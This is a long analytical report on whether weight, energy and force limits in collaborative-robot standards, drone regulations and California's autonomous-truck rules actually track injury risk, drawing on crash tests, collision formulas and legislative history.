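*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* points out that for clamping, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit but keeps the speed formula meant for a body that can move. For a 10 kg arm, the resulting speed limit is only slightly too high, at 0.31 m/s rather than 0.28 m/s. For the 1,000 kg machine, it is 0.14 m/s rather than 0.03 m/s, about five times the correct limit. This method is tolerable for the light arms that usually work beside people, but a legislator should not extend it to heavy vehicles.

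### How far the calculation can be wrong

The body's effective mass comes from a table, but the robot's has to be calculated. ISO/TS 15066 suggests adding half the mass of the robot's moving parts to the mass of whatever it carries. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that this ignores the arm's posture and the direction of impact, and can greatly overestimate the effective mass, making the robot needlessly slow. For example, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, report that the ISO rule gave 5.5 kg for a Franka Emika arm, whereas a calculation from the arm's dynamics gave 2.9 kg.

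The rule can also underestimate effective mass and so allow too high a speed. The heaviest robot in the DLR crash tests weighed 2,350 kg and had an effective mass of 1,870 kg. The rule would use half its weight, 1,175 kg, and let it approach a clamped person about a quarter too fast. The same problem would arise with a wheeled machine that moves as a single block, because its effective mass in the direction of travel is close to its whole mass.

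Even the rule's inputs are uncertain. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer's data on the moving parts for only one of their four robots, the UR10e from Universal Robots, and calculated an effective mass of 10.9 kg. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, assumed about 30 kg of moving parts for the same model, which gives an effective mass of 15 kg, more than a third higher. A regulator therefore can't rely on there being one agreed effective mass to look up, even for a widely available robot.

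Software may alter the effective mass too. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and in their simulations this let the arm work faster within ISO's limits. The method may not work, at least for blows to hard parts of the body, because the lightweight arm in the DLR tests reacted too late to soften a fast impact. If it does work, a software update could change whether a robot complies without changing its weight.

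Sources also disagree about contact area. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* treats ISO's force limits as pressure limits multiplied by an area of up to 1 cm², and concludes that a contact area of 2 cm² would let the robot move twice as fast. DGUV's account of where the numbers came from contradicts this. The force limit is separate from the pressure limit, and a robot must stay within both. The force limit protects deeper tissue, which a wide or padded surface can overload without putting much pressure on the skin.

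DGUV's reading seems safer, and it changes the result considerably. The pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 N/cm². If the pressure is even, a contact of 1 cm² may press with 120 N, and one of 2 cm² with 140 N, because the force limit then takes over. Doubling the area therefore raises the permitted force by only about 17%. A corner of 0.1 cm² reaches the pressure limit at 12 N, or 24 N in a brief blow, and the speed formula would then limit the 10 kg arm to about 0.05 m/s instead of 0.63 m/s. Changing the tool can thus affect the speed limit more than a hundredfold change in mass.

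Engineers may also read the text in different ways. Near the start of ISO/TS 15066, ISO defines contact as *quasi-static* if the body part can be clamped and *transient* if it can recoil. Kirschner and colleagues found that, under a later passage, quasi-static contact must also last for some time. Neither term then fits the contact when a robot strikes a hand on a table and backs away at once, as many modern robots do, because the hand cannot recoil but the contact is short.

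The choice of reading greatly changes the permitted speed. Kirschner and colleagues calculate that the UR10e may move at 1.25 m/s if the engineer gives the hand its listed mass of 0.6 kg, but at only 0.28 m/s if the engineer treats the hand as immovable. They didn't test the higher speeds on a clamped hand because they expected forces above the 500 N that their instrument could bear.

In tests at the lower speeds, for which the formula predicts 280 N, one robot, the Techman TM5, produced 427 N at one position and 292 N at another. For impacts on the back, the formula mostly predicted more force than was measured. Svarny and colleagues made 2,250 collision measurements with three robots and also found the formula too cautious in some settings, where a robot could move at up to four times the calculated speed and still meet the force limit. Padding alone cut the force of free impacts by about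 40%. The formula includes neither padding nor the robot's reaction after contact, so errors in both directions are not surprising.

### Measuring the blow instead

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by measuring the force. They let the robot strike an instrument that imitates the body part with a spring and a layer of rubber, then compare the reading with the table. DGUV's guide sets the stiffness of the spring, for example 75 N/mm for a hand and 10 N/mm for an abdomen. Under the guide, engineers must also switch off any speed or force limit that is not a proper safety function, or assume the worst case, so that an ordinary program setting can't improve the result.

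ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) describes contact tests for professional robots in industry and services, with separate procedures for crushing and impact. In an impact test, the instrument can either slide away, as a person's body would recoil, or stay fixed while the engineer converts the reading. The conversion is needed because a fixed instrument behaves like a clamped person and would exaggerate the force of a blow to someone who is free to move, especially if the machine is heavy. The specification does not cover consumer robots, falls or scraping, and it offers no method for identifying which contacts are likely.

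Testing is also slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed nearly an hour to find a permissible speed for one contact position and one body part. They estimated that three positions and two body parts would take just over five hours, so even a minor change to the installation could mean losing a whole working day of production. A trigger based on measured force would correspond more closely to harm than one based on weight, but it would be much more expensive to check, and the result might no longer be valid after the next change of gripper.

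### The case for cautious limits

Cautious assumptions about a collision lower a robot's permitted speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculated limits for the Franka Emika arm without a tool or load. If the controller has information that the arm can only strike a chest that is free to move, the arm may travel at about 1.5 m/s on average. If it has no information about which body part is in the way or whether the person can recoil, it has to use the limit for a clamped face, about 0.10 m/s. Benzi and colleagues regard such slow movement as a serious drawback for factories.

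There are good reasons to accept it. Evidence on mild injuries is scarce, because researchers can ask volunteers to report when pain starts, but deliberately bruising them to find where injury starts is hard to justify. Tests on clamped hands also showed that the formula can be off by more than 100 N, and a limit close to the true injury threshold would leave no room for such an error. A person who works next to a robot all day may also be bumped repeatedly, and a force that is harmless once may not be acceptable if it recurs every hour.

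A robot appears able to exceed ISO's limits considerably before it injures a healthy adult. ISO's face limit of 65 N is about a tenth of the force at which DLR expected an upper jaw to break. The volunteer in the DLR tests was unhurt after the lightweight arm hit their chest at up to 2.7 m/s, whereas ISO's method would limit that arm to about 0.93 m/s at an effective mass of 4 kg. But one volunteer's result proves little about other people.

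The safety margin in ISO's limits is a problem if they are used to trigger mandatory oversight. If a 70 kg person were a rigid block, the formula would allow them to bump into someone's chest at no more than 0.35 m/s, less than a quarter of brisk walking speed. Real people are soft, so this comparison overstates how hard a pedestrian hits. Even so, a law that required a supervisor for every machine above ISO's limits would apply to many machines that hit no harder than a pedestrian bumping into someone.

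### What happens when a robot exceeds a limit

ISO's limits also differ from oversight triggers in what happens when they are exceeded. Under DGUV's guide, an installation fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The engineer normally reduces the robot's force setting and speed first, then adds larger surfaces, padding or a springy gripper if the pressure is still too high. Where a danger to the head or neck remains, the guide calls for guards, which may be transparent. Contact with the eyes or larynx is not allowed at any force. Large, angular or heavy workpieces are generally unsuitable for this kind of collaborative work.

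A robot can also avoid contact by stopping when somebody enters its area, or by using sensors to slow down and keep its distance as a person approaches. None of these measures adds a human to watch the robot, though the guide does give people other tasks. Somebody has to inspect the installation every year, and a trapped worker must have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. The guide also suggests that third persons should enter the shared area only under supervision, but the supervisor watches the visitor rather than the robot.

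The 2025 edition of part 1 contains something close to a trigger. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, describe a new Class I for robots with moving parts weighing at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 0.25 m/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N. A robot must meet all three limits through its physical capability, without relying on safety software. Any other robot is Class II and needs more reliable safety functions. One way to meet the Class II rules is to keep dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. Class I robots may use simple circuits that do not monitor themselves for faults.

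This makes sense because a weaker machine can fail more often and still pose the same risk. But staying within the class limits doesn't guarantee harmless contact. Ferraro and colleagues interpret the 50 N limit as sustained clamping force. By ISO's speed formula, a 10 kg arm with an effective mass of 5 kg could hit a face at 0.25 m/s with about 105 N, well above the 65 N limit for the face. The installer therefore still has to assess the risk of the finished application.

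Class II requirements apply to the robot's controls and involve a human only through the three-position enabling switch that every Class II robot has. This hand-held control lets the robot move only while a person holds it in the middle position. People use it for tasks such as programming and setting up the arm, but nobody has to hold it during normal production.

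## Do the weight and energy limits for drones track injury?

Aviation regulators attach legal duties to a machine's weight or energy, which ISO largely avoids doing. In the EU and the US, a difference of a few grams or joules can determine whether a drone's owner must register, what its pilot must learn, how close it may fly to bystanders and whether its maker must prove that the design is safe. These rules already assume a remote pilot, so the limits don't determine whether a human oversees the flight. They are still worth studying as triggers because researchers have traced their origins and checked them by crashing drones into dummies.

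### What each number triggers

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sets design limits for drones in the EU's "open" category, which need no flight permit. A companion regulation, 2019/947, sets the duties of owners and pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) sets the American limits for flying over people. Its energy limits are in foot-pounds (ft-lb), each about 1.36 J.

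| Limit | What a drone within it may do | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU: under 250 g, at most 19 m/s | Fly over bystanders, but not crowds | Pilot reads the manual |
| EU: under 900 g, or under 80 J transferred to a head; at most 19 m/s | Fly near bystanders, but not deliberately over them | Owner registers, pilot passes an online test |
| EU: under 4 kg | Fly 30 m from bystanders, or 5 m in a slow mode | Owner registers, pilot passes a further exam |
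| US: 0.55 lb (250 g) or less | Fly over people | Pilot checks the weight and that no propeller would cut skin |
| US: injury less than a rigid object causes with 11 ft-lb (14.9 J) | Fly over people | Maker proves it by an accepted method |
| US: the same with 25 ft-lb (33.9 J) | Fly over people warned of it at a closed site, or pass briefly over others, but never over crowds | Maker proves it by an accepted method |

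In the EU, the owner of a drone under 250 g must register if the drone carries a camera and isn't a toy, or if it could transfer more than 80 J to a person on impact. A 250 g drone would have to hit someone at over 25 m/s to transfer that much energy. In the US, drones under 250 g are exempt from registration only if they are flown recreationally.

These limits still applied in late 2026, but the EU may lower its registration threshold to 100 g. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) raised the idea in February. By June the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had circulated a draft that would also extend operator training and remote identification requirements to lighter drones, according to DroneXL (2026). In September, *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026) still described the changes as proposals.

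An EU official quoted by Space War wanted the change to ensure "that every drone can be linked to a particular operator", a reason unrelated to injury. A recital of Regulation 2019/947 justifies the 250 g registration threshold in a similar way, citing studies showing that drones of 250 g or more "would present risks to security". A registration threshold chosen for security need not track injury. This is a problem because the same 250 g also helps decide which drones may fly over people.

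### Where 80 joules came from

At the end of 2015, the FAA gave a task force less than thirty days to recommend which drones their owners should register. The task force started from a rule of thumb that an object with 80 J of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. Stockwell and Schulman (2016), in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, traced this figure back through its references. The task force cited a 2012 report by MITRE, an American research organisation, which had copied a graph from a British defence ministry report on accidental explosions. The British report relied on an American explosives-safety study, which relied on a safety standard for missile ranges. The standard took its data from a 1968 computer model of casualties in a nuclear war.

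The 1968 researchers had data mainly on fragments lighter than 10 g, and extrapolated to chunks of building weighing 50 kg. They also counted superficial wounds as fatal in 10% of cases, because they assumed that a nuclear war would destroy the health service. Their curve roughly matched an existing rule of thumb of 59 ft-lb (80 J), which reassured them. The 80 J figure is therefore older than the data that later reports cited for it.

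Stockwell and Schulman worked for DJI, a drone manufacturer that had an obvious interest in lighter regulation and a seat on the task force. Their history of the number is still convincing, but their evidence that 80 J is far too strict is weaker. They point to the bean bags and plastic bullets that police fire at 160 to 250 J. According to the graph, at least 80% of those hits would kill, yet American records covered 782 injuries and eight deaths. However, police generally try not to hit the head, and the task force's 30% was for head strikes.

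The FAA took its limits of 11 and 25 ft-lb from the Range Commanders Council, which writes safety standards for US test ranges, including limits for falling debris. *Mass threshold for 'harmless' drones* (la Cour-Harbo, 2017) traces the 25 ft-lb figure to lethality curves in the same 1968 study. The limits correspond to a 1% chance of an AIS 3 injury at 11 ft-lb and of an AIS 4 injury at 25 ft-lb.

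EASA told the FAA that these limits were too conservative and recommended 80 J, citing recalculated results from Gurdjian's skull experiments and newer drone tests. The FAA replied that European drones in the 80 J class must also meet requirements for noise, structure, navigation and data links. Those requirements may prevent some crashes, but they do little to soften a blow to the head. The FAA's reply is therefore much stronger as an argument about overall risk than about how much energy a head can take.

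### Two calculations that gave 250 grams

To turn 80 J into a weight, the task force imagined a drone falling from a height. It speeds up until air drag equals its weight:

½ρACv² = mg,

where ρ is the density of air, A the drone's cross-section, C its drag coefficient, m its mass and g the acceleration of gravity. Solving for v² and multiplying by ½m gives the kinetic energy:

energy = m²g / (ρAC).

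The task force assumed a cross-section of 0.02 m² and a drag coefficient of 0.3. Under those assumptions, a 250 g drone falls at about 26 m/s and has about 83 J of kinetic energy. Stockwell and Schulman object that 0.3 suits a sports car, and that the coefficient for a drone with four arms and propellers is probably closer to 1. With a coefficient of 1, the same drone falls at 14 m/s and has 25 J, and a drone would have to weigh about 450 g to reach 80 J.

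The task force also estimated how often such a drone would kill somebody. It multiplied the crash rate by the density of people, the share of them in the open, the drone's area and the chance that a hit is fatal:

0.01 per hour × 0.004 per m² × 0.2 × 0.02 m² × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour,

or one death in about 20 million flight hours. Stockwell and Schulman show that plausible values for the first four factors change the result by up to a billionfold, while the chance of death from a hit changes it by at most a hundredfold. Where people fly, and how well, could matter far more than the drone's weight. The task force itself warned the FAA not to use 250 g for operating rules. The FAA nevertheless adopted it for flights over people, after a second committee had recommended it, partly because a pilot can check it simply by weighing the drone.

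La Cour-Harbo reached 250 g by another route. Denmark's transport authority recommended that limit in March 2015 on the basis of this research, months before the American task force met, and EASA later cited a preprint. The study set an acceptable rate of one death in 10 million flight hours, roughly that of manned aviation. It then collected the weights of 41 drones of up to 500 g from shop websites and estimated most of their top speeds, largely from promotional videos. The best fit was

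top speed = 21 × m^0.47,

with m in kilograms and speed in m/s. A typical 250 g drone would therefore reach 11 m/s and carry 15 J, but speeds vary, and la Cour-Harbo estimated that 14% of drones at that weight would exceed 25 J. The study chose 25 J as a compromise between the two American debris limits and gave a hit at that energy a one in 1,000 chance of being fatal.

The estimate for all drones up to 250 g taken together was one death in about 36 million hours, well within the target, but for drones weighing exactly 250 g it was one in about 500,000 hours, 20 times worse than the target. The combined estimate assumes that drones' weights are spread over the whole range below the limit, and la Cour-Harbo accepted 250 g because most drones would be somewhat lighter. Both assumptions are less likely to hold now that manufacturers build many models just under 250 g. La Cour-Harbo also left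 out specialised fast drones and suggested that regulators might have to exclude them from the "harmless" category.

The two calculations produce similar weights more or less by coincidence, so they don't confirm each other. The task force assumed a falling drone with 80 J of energy and a 30% chance of killing whoever it hit. La Cour-Harbo assumed a flying drone with about 25 J and a 0.1% chance. The weights are similar only because La Cour-Harbo also assumed far more crashes and over 100 times as many exposed people per square metre.

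### Why a drone can carry more energy than it delivers

At the EU's class limit of 19 m/s, a 250 g drone has ½ × 0.25 × 19² = 45 J of kinetic energy. That is three times the lower American limit of 14.9 J and a third more than the higher one. A 900 g drone at the same speed has 162 J, twice the 80 J that the EU otherwise allows a drone of that class to transfer to a head.

Not all of this energy reaches the person, but the recoil of the head reduces it very little. In the spring model of a collision, when a 250 g drone hits a 4.4 kg head, 95% of the drone's energy, or 43 J, goes into deforming the drone and the head. The head is so much heavier than the drone that it barely moves during the impact. The energy reaching the person is therefore much lower only if the drone absorbs a large share of it.

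A flexible frame acts as a second spring between the drone's mass and the head. The same force F compresses both springs, and each stores F²/(2k), where k is its stiffness, so the less stiff one stores more energy. If the frame is a third as stiff as the head, it takes three-quarters of the 43 J and the head takes about 11 J. Arms that snap off absorb more, and a drone that strikes off-centre keeps some of its energy as it spins away. A hard battery at the front could cancel most of this reduction.

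This is why the American rule limits the severity of the injury instead of the drone's kinetic energy. Any injury the drone causes must be less severe than one from a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 ft-lb. The FAA relied on research by a group of universities called ASSURE, which carried out more than 512 impact tests and simulations with 16 drones and other objects, using crash-test dummies and later cadavers. By the FAA's analysis, a DJI Phantom 3 would need to carry 130 ft-lb (176 J), nearly 12 times as much energy, to match the head injury reading from a rigid object with 11 ft-lb.

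A regulator could not safely divide every drone's kinetic energy by 12, because the ratio applies to one drone in one orientation. ASSURE found that small changes in the drone's angle, or in the point where it hit the head, greatly changed how much energy it transferred. The comparison also used the Head Injury Criterion, on which robots scored well in the DLR tests at speeds that could break facial bones.

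### How Virginia Tech tests for equivalent injury

Manufacturers have to show equivalence by a method that the FAA has accepted. Virginia Tech developed the first one, as the university reported in Virginia Tech's *Test methods for drones help put a crucial rule for safe flights* (2021). Virginia Tech's *Means of compliance* describes the procedure:

1. Engineers review the design to find out how the drone is likely to fail, since that affects how fast it falls and which part hits first. If the manufacturer lacks the data, they may measure the falling speed in a wind tunnel.
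2. They carry out controlled impacts with the drone and with rigid objects that carry 11 and 25 ft-lb, and compare the injury severity.
3. They test whether the moving propellers cut a skin substitute.
4. They compare the results with the legal limits and decide whether the drone needs further safeguards.

A manufacturer supplies about ten aircraft, and the process takes three to four months. Virginia Tech considers drones over 20 lb (9 kg) poor candidates. Virginia Tech (2026) reported that its method now covers parachutes, which it originally excluded, and that the FAA had accepted a Skydio drone for flights over people.

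Comparing two impacts avoids some of the argument over which injury formula is right. A dummy head that is a little too stiff will exaggerate both readings, so part of the error cancels out. Robert Briggs, the chief engineer of Virginia Tech's drone test site, told The Robot Report that treating a drone as a rigid object may be valid for some designs but not for many others.

The benchmark is imprecise, however. A rigid object with 11 ft-lb of kinetic energy could be a small steel ball or a large wooden block, and the ball would put far more pressure on the skull. ASSURE complained that the wording left it unclear how to test. The rule also lets manufacturers use different injury scales, as long as they explain how these cover the most severe injuries likely to occur, so the same drone might pass under one accepted method and fail under another.

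Standards bodies also offer cheaper test methods. ASTM (2021), an American standards organisation, assumes in its test standard that a blunt blow to the head is the most likely cause of serious injury. It describes its simplest method as only a check that the drone never carries more than 54 ft-lb (73 J) of energy at impact anywhere in its flight range. Other methods use a dummy head or a full dummy. Testing with the head alone costs less, but its stiffer mounting can exaggerate the energy transferred.

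### Do drones under 250 grams pass the injury limits?

Savas (2025), in *A Risk-Based Analysis of Lightweight Drones*, added 21 newer models to la Cour-Harbo's list and calculated the energy of all 62. Of the 55 that weigh less than 250 g, three carry more than 14.9 J and none carries more than 25 J. Weight is a poor guide to the order:

| Drone | Weight | Speed used in the study | Energy carried |
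|---|---|---|---|
| X25S racing drone | 198 g | 14 m/s | 19.4 J |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro and DJI Flip | 249 g | 12 m/s | 17.9 J |
| Hubsan Spy Hawk | 180 g | 12 m/s | 13.0 J |
| DJI Mini 3 Pro | 249 g | 10 m/s | 12.5 J |
| E-Flite Blade CX 2 | 227 g | 7 m/s | 5.6 J |

Savas also converted these energies into injuries, using a formula from research on blunt projectiles called the Blunt Criterion (BC):

BC = ln[E / (W^⅓ × T × D)], and AIS = 1.33 × BC + 0.6.

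E is the energy in joules, W the person's mass in kilograms, T the thickness of the body wall and D the width of the object, both in centimetres. On this basis the study rates 19 drones as "high risk", with AIS scores of 6 or more, and 12 of these drones weigh less than 250 g.

These ratings cannot be right. The Mini 4 Pro scores 6.55 on a scale that ends at 6, which means an unsurvivable injury. A 106 g toy flying at 5 m/s scores 3.09, a serious injury, although it carries no more energy than a tennis ball tossed at 7 m/s. The cause appears to be a unit error, because the published scores can be reproduced only by entering the assumed width of 2 cm as 0.02 instead of 2. With the correct value, the Mini 4 Pro scores about 0.4, and the worst drone in the set, at 500 g, scores about 2. La Cour-Harbo used the same formula with a width of 2 and found that an AIS 1 injury takes 24.8 J.

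The study's other injury measure, the Viscous Criterion, combines how fast the chest is compressed with how far it is compressed relative to its depth. Its values have a similar problem, because they correspond to a chest 2 cm deep, while the paper gives an adult's chest depth as 25 to 30 cm.

The energy figures still hold after these corrections, but they depend on published or estimated speeds, which Savas calls both "maximum" and "typical cruising speeds". DJI lists a top speed of 16 m/s for the Mini 4 Pro in sport mode, at which it would carry 32 J, nearly twice the figure in the study. Savas also left out falls, which could be faster still. Other assumptions tend to overstate the harm, because the study treats every drone as rigid and assumes that the person absorbs all its energy.

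The corrected scores don't prove that light drones are harmless either. They estimate injury from a blow to the chest, while the 14.9 J limit corresponds to a 1% chance of serious injury. A drone could exceed that limit and still leave most people it hits with nothing worse than a bruise. Savas did no crash tests but plans some with light drones, which would be much better evidence than any of these formulas.

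### Weighing, calculating or crash-testing

Weight is the easiest of the three measures to check and the least informative. The X25S is lighter than the Blade CX 2 but carries three and a half times as much energy. A 300 g drone that never exceeds 8 m/s carries less than 10 J, but the American rule requires an accepted declaration of compliance before it may fly over people. The rule doesn't require one for a 250 g drone carrying 45 J, provided its propellers won't cut anyone.

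A weight limit is much more useful when combined with a speed limit. The EU's limits of 250 g and 19 m/s together cap the energy in level flight at 45 J, and an inspector can read both figures in the specifications. The American 250 g category has only the general speed limit for small drones, 100 mph (45 m/s), at which a 250 g drone carries 250 J. Boeing asked the FAA to add an injury limit of 10 ft-lb to the category. The FAA refused because pilots could no longer check compliance by weighing the drone. That objection to an injury limit is fair, but it doesn't apply to a speed limit built in by the manufacturer, since pilots would still only have to check the weight.

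Kinetic energy is most useful for identifying low-risk drones. A drone can't transfer more energy than it has, so one that never carries more than 14.9 J, even in a fall, should rarely cause a serious blunt injury. Above that level, kinetic energy is a much weaker guide to injury, as the Phantom 3 shows. A regulator could exempt drones with low kinetic energy and require crash tests only for the others. ASTM's simplest method works similarly, with a higher limit.

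None of these measures suits a collision with an aircraft, because most of the impact speed comes from the aircraft. A hovering 250 g drone struck at 100 m/s delivers up to 1,250 J. An EASA task force expected collisions with the smallest drones to be harmless, at least for large aeroplanes. But La Cour-Harbo argued that even the smallest drones could seriously damage a fast aircraft or a turbine engine, and that keeping drones below a set height works better than limiting their weight.

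Crash tests come closest to measuring the harm to a person on the ground, and separate laceration tests cover propeller injuries, which weight and energy limits do not address. But these tests measure how badly a drone could injure someone, not how likely it is to do so. Several commenters criticised the FAA for paying too little attention to how often drones fail, and it responded by adding a category for drones with an airworthiness certificate, which depends on demonstrated reliability. Other rules combine a drone's size with the number of people below. Even a perfect injury test would not show whether a pilot could prevent the injury, since a drone that loses power above a crowd will fall on it however closely the pilot is watching.

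## Does vehicle weight tell us when a driverless vehicle needs a human?

Drone rules are written for aircraft with a remote pilot, so a drone's weight only changes what the pilot has to do. California has used weight to determine whether a road vehicle may drive itself at all. Since 2018 the same threshold, 10,001 pounds (4,536 kg), has appeared in a ban, in two bills that would have required a human on board, and in the permit rules that replaced the ban.

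### From a ban to a permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set a weight limit in its first rules for vehicles with nobody inside, which took effect in April 2018. The rules banned every autonomous vehicle above that limit, even one with a test driver at the wheel.

The two bills, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, were therefore less strict as written than the existing ban, but they would have stopped the DMV from allowing more than that on its own. Under AB 2286, as the California Assembly Committee on Transportation described it, the DMV would have reported on safety and jobs by 2030 or five years after testing began, and the Legislature would then have held a hearing. Driverless commercial service could have started only after at least another year, and only with the express approval of the Legislature and the governor.

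In his first veto message, Newsom called the existing rules sufficient and noted that draft rules for heavy vehicles were on the way. In his second, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025), he pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. His argument was that California was falling behind, which tells us little about whether the 35 jurisdictions were right to authorise testing.

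At least one other state has used a weight trigger. Kentucky's House Bill 7 of 2024 allowed driverless vehicles but required a human driver in those above 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026. Both legislatures were considering the same trucks, but Kentucky's threshold is about six times California's, which suggests that neither came from injury data. California's probably came from existing truck law, because federal rules also classify many vehicles as commercial motor vehicles starting at 10,001 pounds.

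In 2025 Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly member behind both vetoed bills, tried again with AB 33, which set no weight threshold. It would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle that delivered goods directly to a home, or to a business for its own use or for sale. The requirement therefore depended on the vehicle's task. A full-size truck could in theory have driven between depots with nobody in the cab, while Nuro would have had to withdraw its small delivery vehicles, which drive at 25 mph and cannot take a human operator. The committee's analysts questioned why the state should forbid light vehicles to carry groceries when it lets them carry people. The bill stalled in September 2025, and a Solano Transportation Authority bill list, STA (2026), still showed it as having missed its deadline the following May.

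### What replaced the ban

On 28 April 2026 the DMV lifted the ban. Every manufacturer must now start with a test driver, and weight and speed determine how many miles the vehicle must cover with that driver. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, a vehicle that travels below 25 mph needs 10,000 miles with a driver before it can run without one. Other vehicles up to the weight threshold need 50,000 miles, and heavier ones need 500,000, of which 100,000 must be in California. A heavy vehicle then needs another 500,000 driverless miles before it can enter commercial service.

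This seems a better use of weight than the bills made of it. A regulator who is unsure how dangerous a truck is can reasonably ask for more evidence about it than about a small car, without deciding that it will always need a human. But the test mileage provides less evidence than it appears to. The committee's figures put injuries on American roads at 77 per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would cause about 0.4 injuries in 500,000 miles. If injuries occurred singly and at random, a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 46% chance of completing those miles without injuring anybody. Over 50,000 miles, that chance would rise to 93%. The test driver also prevents some of the injuries that would have shown the fleet to be dangerous.

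Test miles can therefore reveal frequent faults, but not whether a truck kills people slightly more often than a human driver does. The DMV also asks for a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that the vehicle is safe. Covington, a law firm, counts 14 subjects that the safety case must address, and notes that the DMV will evaluate its substance and may bring in outside experts. The rules require that the vehicle not pose an "unreasonable risk", but don't define the term. Manufacturers need a modified permit, with further test miles, if they make any of seven kinds of change, such as altering the level of automation.

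The rules also let the DMV order a company whose vehicles perform badly to put a test driver or other staff back inside them, whatever the vehicles weigh. Until 2026 the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. Unlike a weight threshold, this power takes account of how often the vehicles fail, but someone may have to get hurt before the record is bad enough for the DMV to use it.

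Heavy vehicles must also stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as depots, fuelling stations and shippers' facilities. This rule makes more sense as a way to limit people's exposure to the trucks and the risk that the driving system fails than as a limit on kinetic energy, since it keeps trucks off the streets where they would have the least energy and lets them use highways. The committee's analysts wrote in 2025 that local streets are harder for autonomous vehicles because people behave less predictably there. Driverless trucks of any weight are also barred from carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads.

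The first permits went to the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that Kodiak had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office, each with a safety driver behind the wheel.

### The lawsuit

Days earlier, on 5 August, the truck drivers' union had sued to have the rules repealed. Teamsters California (2026) argued that the DMV had ignored the risk to other motorists, but its main complaint was about procedure. California agencies must study the economic effects of a new regulation in detail if it will cost or bring in $50 million or more in its first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and did not do the study. The union put the direct costs at almost $288 million and the total, including indirect costs, at almost $576 million (Riquelmy, *Union sues California over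 plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*). Much of the difference is money that truck companies would invest in the state, which the union says the DMV should have counted.

The case was still pending in mid-August. A win for the union could remove the rules without any court deciding whether heavy driverless trucks are dangerous. The 2026 election for governor could have the same result, since one candidate, Xavier Becerra, promised to reverse the rules if elected.

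### Safety and jobs

Supporters of a human on board usually start with the record of lighter driverless cars, which have blocked traffic, driven through emergency scenes and held up fire engines. Aguiar-Curry argued that trucks and buses would have more potential to kill in similar failures. The committee added that aeroplanes and some transit vehicles keep a human operator as a fail-safe despite being highly automated. It also raised the risk of fire, which rarely comes up in this debate. Truck drivers must carry extinguishers, but a truck with nobody on board would have no one to use them.

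The industry replies that the danger comes from human drivers, who may drink, text or fall asleep. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023. Industry groups opposing AB 33 said their members' vehicles had driven over 70 million miles on public roads. The committee countered with an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that better perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third of crashes caused by human error. To prevent the rest, companies would have to program their vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

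California's crash record cannot show whether driverless trucks above the weight line need a human, because the state's ban kept them off public roads. Between 2021 and June 2026, companies reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths involving autonomous vehicles to the federal road-safety agency. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. Most of the reported crashes, including those without injuries, were in California.

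Estimates of the jobs at stake vary mainly because they count different people. Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023) reported that the head of the California Labor Federation expected to lose a quarter of a million jobs. The Teamsters' complaint cites more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's figure as about 400,000. These numbers are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because they assume that driverless trucks will eventually do nearly all the work. The DMV's position that no job would disappear is even harder to believe, because saving drivers' wages is a large part of the business case for driverless trucks. Trucking firms answer that they can't find or keep enough drivers anyway. William Hall,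 who owns a container haulage company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 in 2026 that drivers are usually a trucking firm's biggest problem.

Vehicle weight may be a better proxy for jobs than for injuries. A threshold of 10,001 pounds covers larger delivery vans and all heavier trucks, which is roughly the work the Teamsters want to protect. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) attributes the old ban partly to union objections about displaced workers, although the committee says the DMV originally chose the threshold for safety. A legislature may well decide to protect jobs, but crash evidence could then neither support nor refute the threshold, and employing a person on board would matter more than whether that person could brake.

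### One truck, two victims

Peter Finn, co-chair of Teamsters California, said the dangers of robotaxis "scale up exponentially" with trucks that are up to 16 times heavier and travel at highway speeds. How much more dangerous a truck is depends on whom it hits.

The table applies the two-mass collision model to a car, a truck at California's weight threshold and a fully loaded truck of 80,000 pounds (36,287 kg). The model treats a pedestrian as a single 75 kg block, which is crude but good enough for comparing vehicles. The last column assumes that the vehicle hits a parked 2,000 kg car and the two move off together, so the parked car's change of speed equals the striking vehicle's speed multiplied by that vehicle's share of the total mass.

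| Striking vehicle | Its kinetic energy | Energy transferred to a pedestrian | Change of speed of a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kg car at 25 mph | 125 kJ | 4.5 kJ | 12.5 mph |
| 4,536 kg truck at 25 mph | 283 kJ | 4.6 kJ | 17 mph |
| 36,287 kg truck at 25 mph | 2,266 kJ | 4.7 kJ | 24 mph |
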